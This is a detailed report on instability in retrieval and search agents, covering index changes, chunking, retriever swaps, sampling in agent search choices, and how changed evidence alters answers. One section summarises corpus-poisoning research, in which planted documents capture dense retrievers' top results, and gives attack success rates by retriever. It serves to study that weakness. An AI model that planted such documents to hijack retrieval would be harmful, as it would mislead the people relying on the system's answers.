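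When a new document is added, systems that merge BM25 and dense rankings can reorder the existing documents even if their scores stay the same. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and gives each document 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. Suppose document X ranks 1st in the dense list and 10th in the BM25 list, while document Y ranks 4th and 6th. Y leads narrowly, by 0.03078 to 0.03068. If the new document enters the dense list between them, Y drops to 5th in that list and its total falls to 0.03054, which puts X ahead.

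### Deleted, edited and missing documents

Deleting a document reverses displacement. Each document ranked below it moves up one place, and the next one enters at the bottom of the top-k. In dense retrieval, the results don't change in any other way.

In lexical search, deleted documents can still affect the word statistics. Elastic's *Getting consistent scoring*, a page from an older manual for the search engine Elasticsearch, explains that the software at first only marks a document as deleted and keeps counting it until a later clean-up removes it from disk. The same goes for the old version of an edited document.

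Elasticsearch can keep several copies of an index and send queries to them in turn. If one copy has removed its deleted documents and another has not, they hold different word statistics and may rank the same documents differently. Copies may also break ties differently, because each one numbers its documents independently. The same query run twice in a row can therefore return results in a different order. Elastic recommends sending all of a user's queries to the same copy, which makes results more consistent for that user, but two users with the same question may still get different rankings.

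In dense retrieval, an edited document needs a new vector, but a large edit does not always have a large effect on search results. *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding? (2026)* compared how far the vectors of edited pieces of code moved with how often each piece had appeared in the top ten. Even a large move could leave the relevant rankings unchanged if the code had rarely appeared in results, while a much smaller move could change them if the code already ranked near the cutoff. A company that saves money by updating only the vectors of heavily edited documents would therefore miss some edits that affect the results.

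An index that nobody updates is stable but goes out of date. In one test in *LENS* (2026), a collection doubled in size while BM25 and hybrid systems continued to use the old index, and they lost most of their ability to answer questions from the new documents. When someone rebuilds such an index, all the postponed changes affect the results at once.

### Splitting the text into different passages

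Many retrievers rank passages instead of whole documents, so their results also depend on where software splits the text. Moving the splits changes the passages' words, lengths and vectors, even if the documents stay the same.

*Adaptive Chunking* (2026) compared methods of cutting documents into chunks while keeping the retriever and the models the same. A system that selects among several methods scored 67.7% on how completely the retrieved text covered what the questions required, compared with 58.1% for a widely used default method and 59.1% for cutting at page breaks. The test had only 99 questions, but a gap of more than eight points is large for a step that many developers leave at its default setting.

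Changing where documents are split into passages also makes instability harder to measure. Old and new passages have different boundaries, so a tester cannot match them by number and has to compare the documents they come from or the sentences they contain.

One method, the sliding window, starts each new passage halfway through the previous one. This doubles the size of the index compared with laying passages end to end, and a search may return two passages from the same part of a document (*Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval*, 2026). If a shop switches to a sliding window, its index keeps all the old passages and gains about as many similar ones, so the formula predicts that half of the old results will still appear. Two overlapping passages about delivery could also take up two of the refund agent's four places.

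Another method, semantic chunking, uses an embedding model to find where the topic changes and cuts the text there. In the Google benchmark, the embedding model under test was also used to place the cuts. When one model does both jobs, replacing it can change the passages as well as their vectors.

### Replacing the retriever

A new embedding model replaces every vector in the index, so it can change which documents a search returns and in what order. Wang and colleagues compared three models on 5,000 documents and 100 queries. They used exact search, so the differences in results came from the models alone.

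| Models | Overlap of the top 50 | RBO | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE and E5 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| BGE and Qwen | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| E5 and Qwen | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The models' lists overlap far more than they would by chance, since two random lists of 50 would share only 1% of their documents. But switching from one model to another would replace about half of the list and reorder much of the rest. Enlarging a collection by a quarter, as Wang and colleagues did, replaced a fifth.

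Two features of the test may exaggerate the disagreement. First, a top 50 drawn from only 5,000 documents probably includes many that have little to do with the query, and there is little reason to expect models to agree on those. But RBO, which gives more weight to the top ranks, was only slightly higher than overlap. Second, Wang and colleagues name their third model as Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a general language model, rather than the Qwen3 retriever that Li and colleagues tested. This may have lowered its agreement with the others. But BGE and E5, both built for retrieval, still shared only 54% of their results.

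A retriever that succeeds on more questions than its predecessor can still fail on some that its predecessor handled. Irankhah and Arif tested this by replacing BM25 with BGE, E5 and SPLADE. They counted a negative flip when BM25 had found at least one relevant passage for a question and its replacement found none. All three replacements succeeded on more questions than BM25, but all three also had negative flips. On NQ, for example, E5 raised the number of questions with a relevant passage in the top ten from 1,600 to 2,959, gaining 1,422 questions and losing 63.

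| Dataset | BM25 successes lost, top result only | BM25 successes lost, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 29–38% | 4–6% |
| HotpotQA | 9–10% | about 2% |
| FiQA | 18–23% | 9–12% |

A longer list gives the new retriever more chances to include a relevant passage, which helps explain the lower losses in the top ten. But the low figure for HotpotQA is misleading, because its questions require several facts and the count requires only one relevant passage. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to appear in the top ten, losses rose to between 12% and 17%. The stricter count is more informative for an agent that must combine several documents.

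Changing a retriever's settings did much less damage than replacing the retriever. Lowering BM25's k₁ from 1.5 to 1.2, or its b from 0.75 to 0.65, lost 0.1% to 1.4% of the top-ten successes.

Numerical precision probably matters even less. Software can store numbers in shorter formats to save time and memory, which slightly changes the embeddings. Wang and colleagues found that switching from the 32-bit format to the 16-bit format FP16 moved vectors by about 0.0006, and that switching to BF16, another short format, moved them by about 0.006. They did not test the effect on rankings, but the swap condition limits it for unit-length vectors. If the query's vector moves by 0.006 while two document vectors stay fixed 0.632 apart, the change can overturn a lead of at most 0.004, so only documents with nearly tied scores could trade places.

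### Repeating a search when nothing has changed

Wang and colleagues got repeatable rankings from approximate indexes with fixed seeds. The rankings stayed identical when a graphics processor ran the search and when four machines shared the documents between them. The embedding models were just as repeatable, even with settings that allow small random variations in the calculations. Ning and Li ran 1,800 searches twice on a frozen web index and got the same documents in the same order for every search.

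Approximate search therefore does not have to give random results. If a developer's own index returns different lists for the same query, the cause is more likely to be a changed document, model, setting or build.

The tests don't show how much two separate builds of an index can differ, because Wang and colleagues used the same seed for every build. A seed fixes the random choices that software makes while building an index, such as how to link vectors in a graph or where to start the clusters.

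The order in which documents are added to a graph index also affects search accuracy. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) compared indexes built by adding the same vectors in different orders. On one collection, random order raised accuracy in the top ten by an average of 2.0 percentage points over the original file order, and by 3.7 points at the setting that examined the fewest candidates. On another collection, the average gain was only 0.1 points.

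Real collections rarely grow in random order. According to *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024), insertion order is especially a concern when similar items arrive together, as when a shop adds a new product category. An index that has grown over several years may therefore return slightly different results from one built yesterday from the same articles.

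Results from a hosted search service can also change because the provider updates the collection, changes the ranking method or sends a repeated query to a different copy of the index. The customer usually cannot control any of this. A company can save a snapshot of its own help articles, but it cannot stop the live web from changing.

### Repeating a web search

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), who developed an agent that writes research reports, measured in *DR Tulu* how much Google's results vary. They took 100 queries of the kind such an agent sends and compared results from two searches made at nearly the same time, and from two made about a week apart.

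| Results compared | Shared, at once | Shared, a week apart | Same rank, at once | Same rank, a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Top 3 | 2.53 | 2.04 | 2.35 | 1.71 |
| Top 5 | 4.20 | 3.34 | 3.48 | 2.22 |
| Top 10 | 7.67 | 6.01 | 5.64 | 2.93 |

When a search was repeated immediately, an average of 2.33 of the top ten results were different, and the first result changed for 12% of the queries. After a week, an average of 3.99 of the ten were different. The variation between two immediate searches was therefore more than half as large as the change over a week. A developer who attributes every difference between this week's results and last week's to new web pages would greatly overestimate how fast the web changes.

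Some of the variation may be harmless. In one example, two searches about the spy and novelist E. Howard Hunt both returned his Amazon author page, but at different web addresses, so a comparison by address would count one result lost and another gained. But his Goodreads page also rose from fourth place to second, which would matter to an agent that reads only the first two or three results.

Shao and colleagues did not identify the causes, and an outside user has little chance of doing so. The variation could come from differences between copies of an index, as happens in Elasticsearch, or from updates or experiments by the search company.

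### Documents planted to capture a ranking

Web pages also change because their owners want them to rank higher. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman and Tennenholtz (2026) model this as a game in which publishers rewrite their documents in response to the rankings. They analyze two methods for making search results more varied and show that publishers may never stop rewriting, so the collection can keep changing rapidly. They also design ranking methods that guarantee a stable outcome, but find an inherent trade-off between stability and diversity.

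The worst case is corpus poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents designed to appear in the results for many queries. A planted article could harm the refund agent even if it contained no false information, because it would push out the 14-day rule if it took any of the top four places.

Li and colleagues tested such attacks on eight dense retrievers, using collections of millions of documents. They planted at most 50 documents and counted an attack on a query as successful if at least one of them reached the top 20 results. The simulated attacker had full access to the retriever, which makes this a severe test.

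The attacks' success rate varied widely between retrievers. Attacks on Contriever, the oldest design in the group, succeeded for about half of the queries in its best case and nearly all in its worst. Attacks on GTE never succeeded. ReasonIR and Qwen3 also resisted well, while the other retrievers fell in between and often did much worse on one dataset than on another. Training retrievers for reasoning did not consistently protect them.

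An attack is much harder when the attacker does not know which retriever a shop uses. Documents designed for one retriever succeeded against another for fewer than 1% of queries. Keeping the retriever secret is only a partial defense, however, because all eight retrievers are publicly available and an attacker who guesses the right one can study it in full. Li and colleagues also caution that other kinds of attack by outsiders may work better.

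If 50 ordinary passages were added to HotpotQA's collection of 5.2 million, they would reach the top 20 results for only about one query in 5,000. In contrast, 50 planted documents reached Contriever's top 20 for more than 99% of queries.

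## How an agent's own search decisions vary

A shop's refund agent might read different help articles when a customer sends the same message twice, even if the shop hasn't changed the articles, the index or the model. The agent chooses whether to search, what to search for, how many queries to send at once and when to stop, and each of these choices can differ between runs.

### Why identical runs come apart

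A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score z for every possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature T sets how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the refund agent starts its query with "refund" 60% of the time and "return" 40% of the time. At 0.7, a common setting, those probabilities become 64% and 36%, so two runs would still start with different words 46% of the time.

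The agent's other choices are sampled in the same way. At each step, the model either writes a search call, which starts or continues the search, or begins its answer, which ends it. Small differences add up over a run, so two runs with a 95% chance of agreeing on each decision have only about a 60% chance of agreeing on ten in a row.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions at a temperature of 0.7. Each question came with a fixed set of ten paragraphs to search, so the collection could not cause any variation. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences, GPT-5 produced 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2.

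At a temperature of 0, the software should always pick the highest-scoring token. In a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs each, this setting made Claude and Gemini fully repeatable, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3. One possible reason is that servers do not always do the calculations in the same way, and a tiny numerical difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

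### Whether to search

Models differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models, GPT-5.3-chat ran a search on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. The developer's instructions explain some of this difference. With its own search instructions, o4-mini ran a search on 634 prompts, but with those of GPT-5.3-chat it did so on only 478. GPT-5.3-chat, however, ran a search on at most 169 prompts with any of the three sets of instructions tested. A company that replaces its model may therefore change how often its agent searches, even if it keeps the same instructions and index.

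Incidental words in a question also affect whether an agent searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast answered questions meant to lie outside their stored knowledge. They searched on 98–99% of the questions that contained a time cue such as "2025" or "recent", but on only 77–82% of those without one. A customer who asks for the "current" refund period may therefore be more likely to trigger a search than one who asks for the refund period.

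*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* is a larger test of how wording affects adaptive RAG systems, which search only when it seems necessary. The benchmark takes 500 questions from each of six datasets and adds six machine-made variants of each question: informal, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelled and ungrammatical. Twelve volunteers also wrote two rewrites for each of 600 questions, for a total of 22,200 queries.

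QwQ-32B's flip rate of up to 55%, mentioned earlier, is the share of questions for which at least one of the two human rewrites changed the model's decision about whether to search. The share of individual rewrites that changed the decision is therefore between 27.5% and 55%.

Sampling probably explains little of this. On one dataset, the flip rate was 44.6% at temperature 0 and 42.7% at temperature 1. If sampling were the main cause, the rate should have been much lower at temperature 0.

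Changes in meaning may explain more of the flips. The instructions let the volunteers drop or add information as long as the original answer still fitted. One question asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier, but its rewrite asked who was born first, which calls for a person instead of a film. Some flips may therefore be reasonable answers to a different question.

The benchmark also measured accuracy. In Search-o1, one of its two methods, the model writes search requests as it reasons. With this method and BM25, QwQ-32B correctly answered 63.4% of one set of multi-step questions, but 50.6% when the questions contained misspellings. Three repeats gave averages of 62.2% and 49.0%, with standard deviations below two points, so sampling variation does not explain the drop. The misspellings were severe, however, as in "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri".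 Skipped searches cannot explain the whole loss, because the models failed to make a necessary search for at most 9.4% of misspelled questions.

The paper concludes that larger models were more accurate but not more robust, though its evidence on robustness is mixed. On the multi-step questions with Search-o1, rewording changed QwQ-32B's number of searches by an average of 78–88%, compared with 40–54% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but QwQ-32B's answers varied less in meaning than Llama's. The two models also come from different families, and only QwQ was built for reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

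How much harm a skipped search does depends on the model and the question. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, this time with search disabled. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.3-chat's factuality fell from 3.50 to 2.81, while Claude's rose slightly from 3.29 to 3.41. The refund agent depends more on search, since a model is unlikely to have learned one shop's refund period in training.

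### What to ask

An agent draws its first search query from the earlier conversation as well as the customer's latest message. In the chat logs that Amani and colleagues studied, about 80% of the terms in first queries appeared in the earlier conversation and about 30% in the latest message, with some terms in both. The agent may therefore write different queries for two customers who type the same refund request if one of them asked about delivery first.

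Agents vary more when requests are vague. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared six models and found that ambiguous tasks lowered one measure of consistency by 0.74 standard deviations. The paper calls task clarity a stronger influence than the choice of model, which explained 8% of the variance. Assuming equal numbers of clear and ambiguous tasks, the 0.74 difference means ambiguity explained about 12%, which is only modestly more.

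In the same paper, 60% of first differences between runs occurred within the first two steps. Mehta found that Llama's runs had separated by the second step for 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. During these two steps, the agent is usually still writing its first queries. A slight change in their wording may be enough to swap two articles with nearly tied scores at the cutoff, as the swap condition predicts.

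Later queries can diverge further. In one example from the adaptive-RAG benchmark, the agent's first two queries were almost the same whether it started from the original question about the two film directors or from the human rewrite. By the fourth query, the agent working from the rewrite was searching for a "korean movie director", although the film is Ethiopian, and it no longer found the evidence it needed.

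### How many queries to send at once

Many agents can send several queries in parallel before reading any results. In the chat logs, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek did this, while Claude sent one query at a time. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. When Amani and colleagues used models from the same companies through APIs instead of the chat apps, only GPT-5.3-chat sent parallel queries. The software around a model therefore probably also affects this choice.

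The number of queries matters because each one gets its own top-k. If the refund agent sends three queries, it can receive up to twelve different articles, and a fourth query can add four more. If each query independently has a 30% chance of retrieving the 14-day rule, the chance that at least one retrieves it is 66% with three queries and 76% with four. Real queries about the same request tend to be similar, so the fourth usually adds less than this, but it can still retrieve an article that ranked just below the cutoff for the others.

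Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six agents that used the same retriever and software. The agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.9 queries per search turn. On the same question, a one-standard-deviation increase in queries per turn was associated with a gain of two to four percentage points in accuracy. Parallel queries are not essential, though, since Kimi K2.6 reached 69.2% accuracy while sending nearly all of its queries one at a time.

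### When to stop

The number of searches an agent makes can vary widely between runs even if its chance of stopping stays the same. An agent with a 25% chance of stopping after each search makes four searches on average, but a quarter of its runs end after one search and a tenth take more than eight. Real agents are more likely to stop once they have found something useful, so their runs should vary less than this as long as they recognize good evidence.

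*Think Before You Link* (2026) studied agents that match names in a text to database entries. One small model trained to reason before acting made exactly one search in 68% of cases. Models without that training kept searching, although their second search was the most productive, and their queries got worse. They repeated an earlier query word for word only 0.3% of the time on the second search, but 34% of the time by the twentieth.

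Long searches brought little new evidence in Liu and Zhu's study too. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches turned up no relevant document the agent had not already found. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those that ended in a correct one. Long searches do not necessarily cause wrong answers, because an agent that cannot find the evidence has good reason to keep looking. When Shao and colleagues varied their research agent's maximum number of tool calls, performance typically stopped improving at about five.

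Extra searches can still change what the model reads. Suppose the refund agent finds the 14-day rule on its first search. In one run it stops and declines the refund. In another it searches again, finds the outdated 30-day rule, and has to decide which one applies.

### Ten runs of the same 739 questions

The most detailed evidence on all four choices comes from *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026), an Adobe study of a deployed agent that answers questions about product documentation. The study ran each of 739 questions ten times, with the same model, tools, documents and sampling settings across all 7,390 runs. Each question was paired with a page that answers it, and a run counted as a hit if the agent retrieved that page.

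| How hits are counted | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| At least one of the ten runs | 69.4% |
| Average run | 61.5% |
| All ten runs | 50.9% |

These rates make it possible to separate consistently bad retrieval from unstable retrieval. For 30.6% of the questions, or about 226, the agent never found the page. For 50.9%, or about 376, it always did. The remaining 18.5%, about 137 questions, had some hits and some misses. Since the questions with ten hits contribute 50.9 points to the average of 61.5%, the unstable ones must supply the other 10.6 points:

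$$\frac{61.5-50.9}{69.4-50.9}=\frac{10.6}{18.5}\approx 0.57$$

The agent found the correct page in about 57% of its runs on the unstable questions. Making the search more repeatable would help only with these questions. When the agent missed the page in all ten runs, the cause might be a missing document, a poor retriever, or queries that are bad in the same way every time.

The gap between 69.4% and 50.9% also depends on the number of runs. More runs could only widen it or leave it unchanged, because each question would have more chances to produce both a hit and a miss. A user who asks a question twice would notice the problem less often than the gap suggests. The three rates imply that, for two runs of the same question, one found the page and the other missed it between 4% and 10% of the time, depending on how evenly hits and misses were split on the unstable questions.

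Gupta and colleagues also tested a simpler system that searched once and then answered. It found the correct page in 61.8% of runs, practically the same rate as the agent that planned its own searches. A language model judged the agent's answers much more complete than the simpler system's (97.0% against 74.4%) but less well supported by the retrieved documents (82.9% against 95.7%). Nobody checked those judgments against human ratings.

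### Where the Adobe runs diverged

Ten runs of each question give 45 pairs, or 33,255 pairs across all questions. A language model classified the two answers as different in 8,092 pairs, or about 24%. Gupta and colleagues then compared the logs of each of these pairs and recorded the first step at which the two runs' actions differed.

| First difference between the runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
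| Search behavior, total | 3,555 | 43.9% |
| – number of queries in the first round | 1,623 | 20.1% |
| – wording of the queries | 1,363 | 16.8% |
| – number of queries or type of tool in the second round | 569 | 7.0% |
| Final text only (generation) | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 990 | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| Other | 243 | 3.0% |

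In one pair of runs, the agent answered a question about usage reports. It sent four queries in the first round of one run and three in the first round of the other, and only the run with four included a search for audit logs. In another pair, the agent answered whether a product was a data management platform, searching first in one run but not searching in the other. The study counts this as a difference in the number of steps, although the difference is in whether the agent decided to search.

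The table shows where runs first differed, which is not necessarily why their answers differed. Two runs might send three and four queries, both find the correct page, and then phrase the rule differently for an unrelated reason. Gupta and colleagues would still attribute that pair to retrieval. If the 25,163 pairs with equivalent answers differed in their first-round query count just as often as the pairs with different answers, the query count would not explain the different answers. Gupta and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether fixing the number of queries makes the answers more consistent.

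The sorting rules also make a difference in query count easier to register than a difference in wording. Any difference in count is enough, but a difference in wording registers at the same step only if the word similarity of two matched queries is below 0.40. "Refund period unwanted item" and "refund deadline unwanted kettle" share two of their four words, so their similarity is 0.50 and they would count as alike. Some of these pairs fall into a later category for subtle changes in wording, which is part of the 16.8%, but others may fall under reasoning or number of steps. The study did not test other thresholds, so the exact shares are less reliable than the broad finding that most runs diverged before the final answer.

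Some pairs in the generation category may have had different evidence, because the comparison covered the queries and steps but not the retrieved documents. It could treat two queries that differ by one word as the same, even if they returned different pages. The study also counts only one page per question as correct, though other pages may contain the answer, and it covers only one company's system.

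Search and generation contribute differently to variation in other systems. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) repeated identical queries to Reddit Answers, which answers questions from Reddit posts, and attributes essentially all variation to retrieval. Among large communities, 89.6% of the repeats that retrieved the same posts also produced nearly identical answers. For small communities, the figure was 74.8%, compared with 0.01% when the posts differed. However, an outside tester cannot rule out that the service sometimes returned a saved response, which alone would make both the posts and the text match.

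An agent's answers can vary just as often without search. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports a test in which a model received six requests for business software recommendations six times each. The model's top recommendation changed for four of the six requests with search on, and for four with search off. Six requests are too few to compare the rates closely, but they show that a change in an agent's answer doesn't prove its search changed.

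### Were the queries or the retriever at fault?

Liu and Zhu argue that when an agent never finds the evidence, the cause is its queries rather than its retriever. They tested six agents on 830 difficult questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents contain enough information to derive each answer. All six agents used the same dense retriever, which returned five results per query.

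Liu and Zhu sorted the errors by whether any of these key documents had appeared in the agent's results. For five of the six agents, no key document had appeared in 51.6% to 64.1% of errors. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the figure was 48.0%. In the remaining errors, the agent had found at least one key document.

The split between errors made with and without key evidence depends on how one counts. Runs that ended without an answer count as errors, and excluding them lowers Kimi's share of errors with no key document to 24.4%. Counting a single key document as enough understates how many errors involve missing evidence, because some questions need several documents. In 43.2% of the errors that gpt-oss-120b made after finding key evidence, it had found only part of that evidence.

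With the same retriever, gpt-oss-120b found an average of 52.0% of the key documents and GLM 5.1 found 78.7%. Liu and Zhu conclude that this spread "can only be query-side", meaning that it comes from the queries the agents wrote. GLM 5.1 found more with fewer searches, making a median of 14 per question compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b.

The argument holds for differences between agents. On 366 of the 830 questions, some agents found key evidence and others did not, so the retriever could return it when given the right queries. Agents that found the evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with only 2.2% for those that missed it. Even here, "query-side" has to include the decision to stop searching and practical faults, such as the wrong formatting that caused about 11% of one agent's search calls to fail. Each agent answered each question only once, so some of the disagreement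 on individual questions may be due to chance, as when the Adobe agent missed a page it found on other runs.

The argument does not show that the retriever was blameless for the errors. Holding the retriever fixed reveals how much the agents matter, but to see how much the retriever matters, one has to hold the agent fixed and change the retriever. *AgentIR* (2026) did this on the same benchmark with Tongyi DeepResearch, one of Liu and Zhu's six agents:

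| Retriever | Accuracy of the same agent |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Embed-4B | 48.7% |
| AgentIR-4B | 66.3% |

Replacing the retriever raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, close to the 36-point gap between the best and worst of Liu and Zhu's agents. Some of the gain in the table's last step may come from extra information, because AgentIR-4B receives the agent's reasoning as well as the query. But the step from BM25 to Qwen3-Embed-4B, where both retrievers receive only the query, still adds 14.7 points.

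How well a query works depends on the retriever. An agent that writes "unneeded" instead of "unwanted" may fail with BM25 and succeed with a dense retriever. In *To Optimize or Not to Optimize*, Zhao and Li (2026) found that the same query expansion method produced markedly different gains with different retrieval systems. Many of the errors that Liu and Zhu blame on queries could therefore probably be fixed either by teaching the agent to write different queries or by giving it a retriever that handles the ones it already writes.

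## When different search results lead to a different answer

A refund agent may give the same reply on Monday and Tuesday even if it reads different articles each day. Whether the reply changes depends mostly on which articles differ and what the model would have said without them.

### What can change an answer

Changes to the four articles the agent retrieves are usually harmless as long as the articles still include the 14-day refund rule, which determines the correct answer. Without it, the model may respond that it doesn't have the answer, transfer the customer to a person, or give a refund period that is common in other shops.

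Even if the search still returns the passage that contains the answer, the model's answer can change when the search also returns a plausible passage that contradicts it. If an article with the outdated 30-day rule replaces one of the other articles, the model has to choose between two rules. Dates on the articles would help, but without them the choice may depend on the order of the two passages.

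Whether different search results change the answer also depends on what the model learned in training. Most models will name Paris as the capital of France whatever a search returns, but they rely on search for a particular shop's refund period.

An answer is also less likely to change when many documents in the collection state the same fact. If each of eight retrieved web pages independently has a 30% chance of stating a fact, at least one of them states it 94% of the time, so a second search that returned eight completely different pages would usually lead to the same answer. A company's own documents may repeat facts less often. For example, a shop may state its refund period in only one article. Tests on web questions could therefore understate the risk for company documents.

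### Asking the same questions after a collection has grown

The study by Ning and Li measures how often answers change when most of the evidence changes. It used 400 questions from NQ and web pages from a collection called FineWeb, which was expanded from one part to seven. The model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, received up to 1,200 characters of each document and could use its own knowledge or reply "UNKNOWN". It answered every question twice before the expansion and twice after. Each pair of answers used identical retrieved text, so any difference within a pair came from the model.

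For question i, let wᵢ be the agreement between repeats, averaged over the two collections. Let cᵢ be the average agreement over the four pairs that combine one answer from each collection. Excess answer churn is the average difference between them:

$$\hat{D}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-c_i)=(1-\bar{c})-(1-\bar{w})$$

In the second form, the first bracket is the disagreement across the expansion (21.125%) and the second is the repeat noise, or disagreement between repeats (10.875%). The difference is 10.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.2 to 13.4. A language model judged which answers meant the same, without seeing the documents, the reference answers or which collection each answer came from.

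Subtracting the baseline matters even more when a program compares the text of the answers instead of their meaning. By that measure, answers differed 81.2% of the time across the expansion and 74.8% of the time when nothing had changed, a difference of only 6.4 percentage points.

Excess churn gives little weight to partial shifts and is not the share of questions whose answer changed. Suppose the refund agent says "14 days" in 90% of runs before an update and 50% after it, and says "30 days" in the rest. An answer from before the update differs from one after it half the time. Two answers from the same version differ 18% of the time before the update and 50% after it, an average of 34%. Excess churn is therefore 16 points, although the probability of the right answer fell by 40 points. With two possible answers, the measure equals the square of the shift in probability, so a 10-point shift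 adds only one point.

Complete switches therefore account for most of the result. The 40 stable flips, in which one repeated answer changed to another, contribute 10.0 of the 10.25 points.

Some of those flips could be due to chance. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers in every run, its repeats disagree half the time, and one question in eight looks like a stable flip. No other mix of answers produces more chance flips for the same amount of repeat noise. Repeat noise of 10.9% could therefore account for at most about 11 flips among 400 questions, so the new documents probably caused most of the 40.

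A flip is not always an error. For example, one question asked for the top three in the Grand National horse race without naming a year, and the model gave the 2013 result before the expansion and the 2019 result after it. Adding more documents also sometimes reversed a flip. Ning and Li also tested three parts of the collection, and the model changed its answers to six questions with three parts, then returned to its original answers with seven.

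### Most answers survived

Expanding the collection replaced about 85% of the evidence, leaving an average of 1.19 of the original eight documents in place. Answers from before and after the expansion still agreed in meaning 78.9% of the time. Repeated runs on an unchanged collection agreed 89.1% of the time, so replacing most of the evidence lowered agreement by only 10.2 percentage points.

Overlap between the search results was also a poor predictor of which answers would change. The results shared an average of 0.83 documents for questions with a stable flip and 1.23 for the others, but the statistical tests were inconclusive.

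The effect was much smaller on 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The documents changed about as much, but answers across the expansion agreed 94.6% of the time. Excess churn was 2.125 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 4.5, and only five questions had a stable flip.

Prior knowledge may explain the difference, because a model that can already answer a question may be less likely to change its answer when given a new document. Without any documents, the model's answers matched the reference for 68.3% of the TriviaQA questions and 17.6% of the NQ questions. This comparison is rough because strict matching penalizes wordy answers. Another possible explanation is that popular trivia appears on more web pages. Ning and Li did not test either explanation.

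In the NQ flips, the new documents moved the model away from the answer it gave without documents about as often as they moved it towards that answer. The model had a stable no-document answer in 29 of the 40 flips. That answer matched only the pre-expansion answer in 11 cases, only the post-expansion answer in 10, and neither in 8.

The system was more accurate without retrieval in this test. Exact match was 17.6% without retrieval and 15.1% with the full collection on NQ, and 68.3% and 63.8% on TriviaQA. A search system built for these questions might have a different rate of churn. A larger model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, had excess churn of 8.75 points on 100 of the NQ questions, so the effect was not limited to one model, though both models come from the same company.

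### Why average accuracy barely moves

The 400 NQ questions give 800 pairs of answers, each with one answer from before the expansion and one from after. In 46 pairs only the earlier answer matched the reference, and in 34 only the later one did. The net loss of 12 matches out of 800 is the 1.5-point drop in exact match.

Another 155 pairs changed from one non-matching answer to a different non-matching answer, a change exact match cannot detect. Likewise, in 35 of the 40 stable flips, none of the four answers matched the reference. Some of these answers were correct, because exact match rejects a full sentence even when it contains the right name.

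Adding search to a model can likewise change many answers with little effect on overall accuracy. *NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 252 everyday questions about photos from users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Giving Qwen3.5-397B search tools corrected 33 wrong answers but made 28 right ones wrong, so accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 37.7%. The model answered each question once with search and once without, so some of the 61 changes may be random variation between runs.

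Rewording a question can also change many answers while leaving the average score nearly unchanged. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* tested this with five paraphrases of each question. A dense retriever supplied five passages, and Llama 3.1 8B answered without random sampling. Exact match fell only from 56.0% on the original questions to 55.0% on the paraphrases for TriviaQA, and from 37.0% to 36.4% for HotpotQA. But answers to two paraphrases of the same question disagreed 22% of the time on TriviaQA and 38% of the time on HotpotQA.

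These figures are compatible because an average does not show which questions the system got right. If a system answers 56% of questions correctly under each of two wordings, it may get the same questions right both times, or the two sets may share as few as 12% of all questions. The share of questions it gets right under only one wording can therefore be anything from 0% to 88%.

Wrong answers can also change into other wrong answers. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, only 11% of answers to paraphrases contained the reference answer, so at most 22% of pairs could include a right answer. Yet 51.8% of pairs disagreed, so at least about 30% of pairs consisted of two different wrong answers.

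The stable averages also depended on careful paraphrasing. For questions with short answers, the researchers showed the paraphrasing model the correct answer so that it would preserve the meaning. Without this step, exact match on HotpotQA fell to 27.4%, because many of the paraphrases had become different questions.

### Separating the retriever's part from the model's

The same experiment included a fixed-evidence test, which held the passages constant while the wording changed. Each paraphrase first retrieved its own five passages. Then all paraphrases of a question received the passages found for the original wording. A language model judged how often the answers disagreed:

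| Questions | Each paraphrase's own passages | Same passages for all | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 22.2% | 11.5% | 48% |
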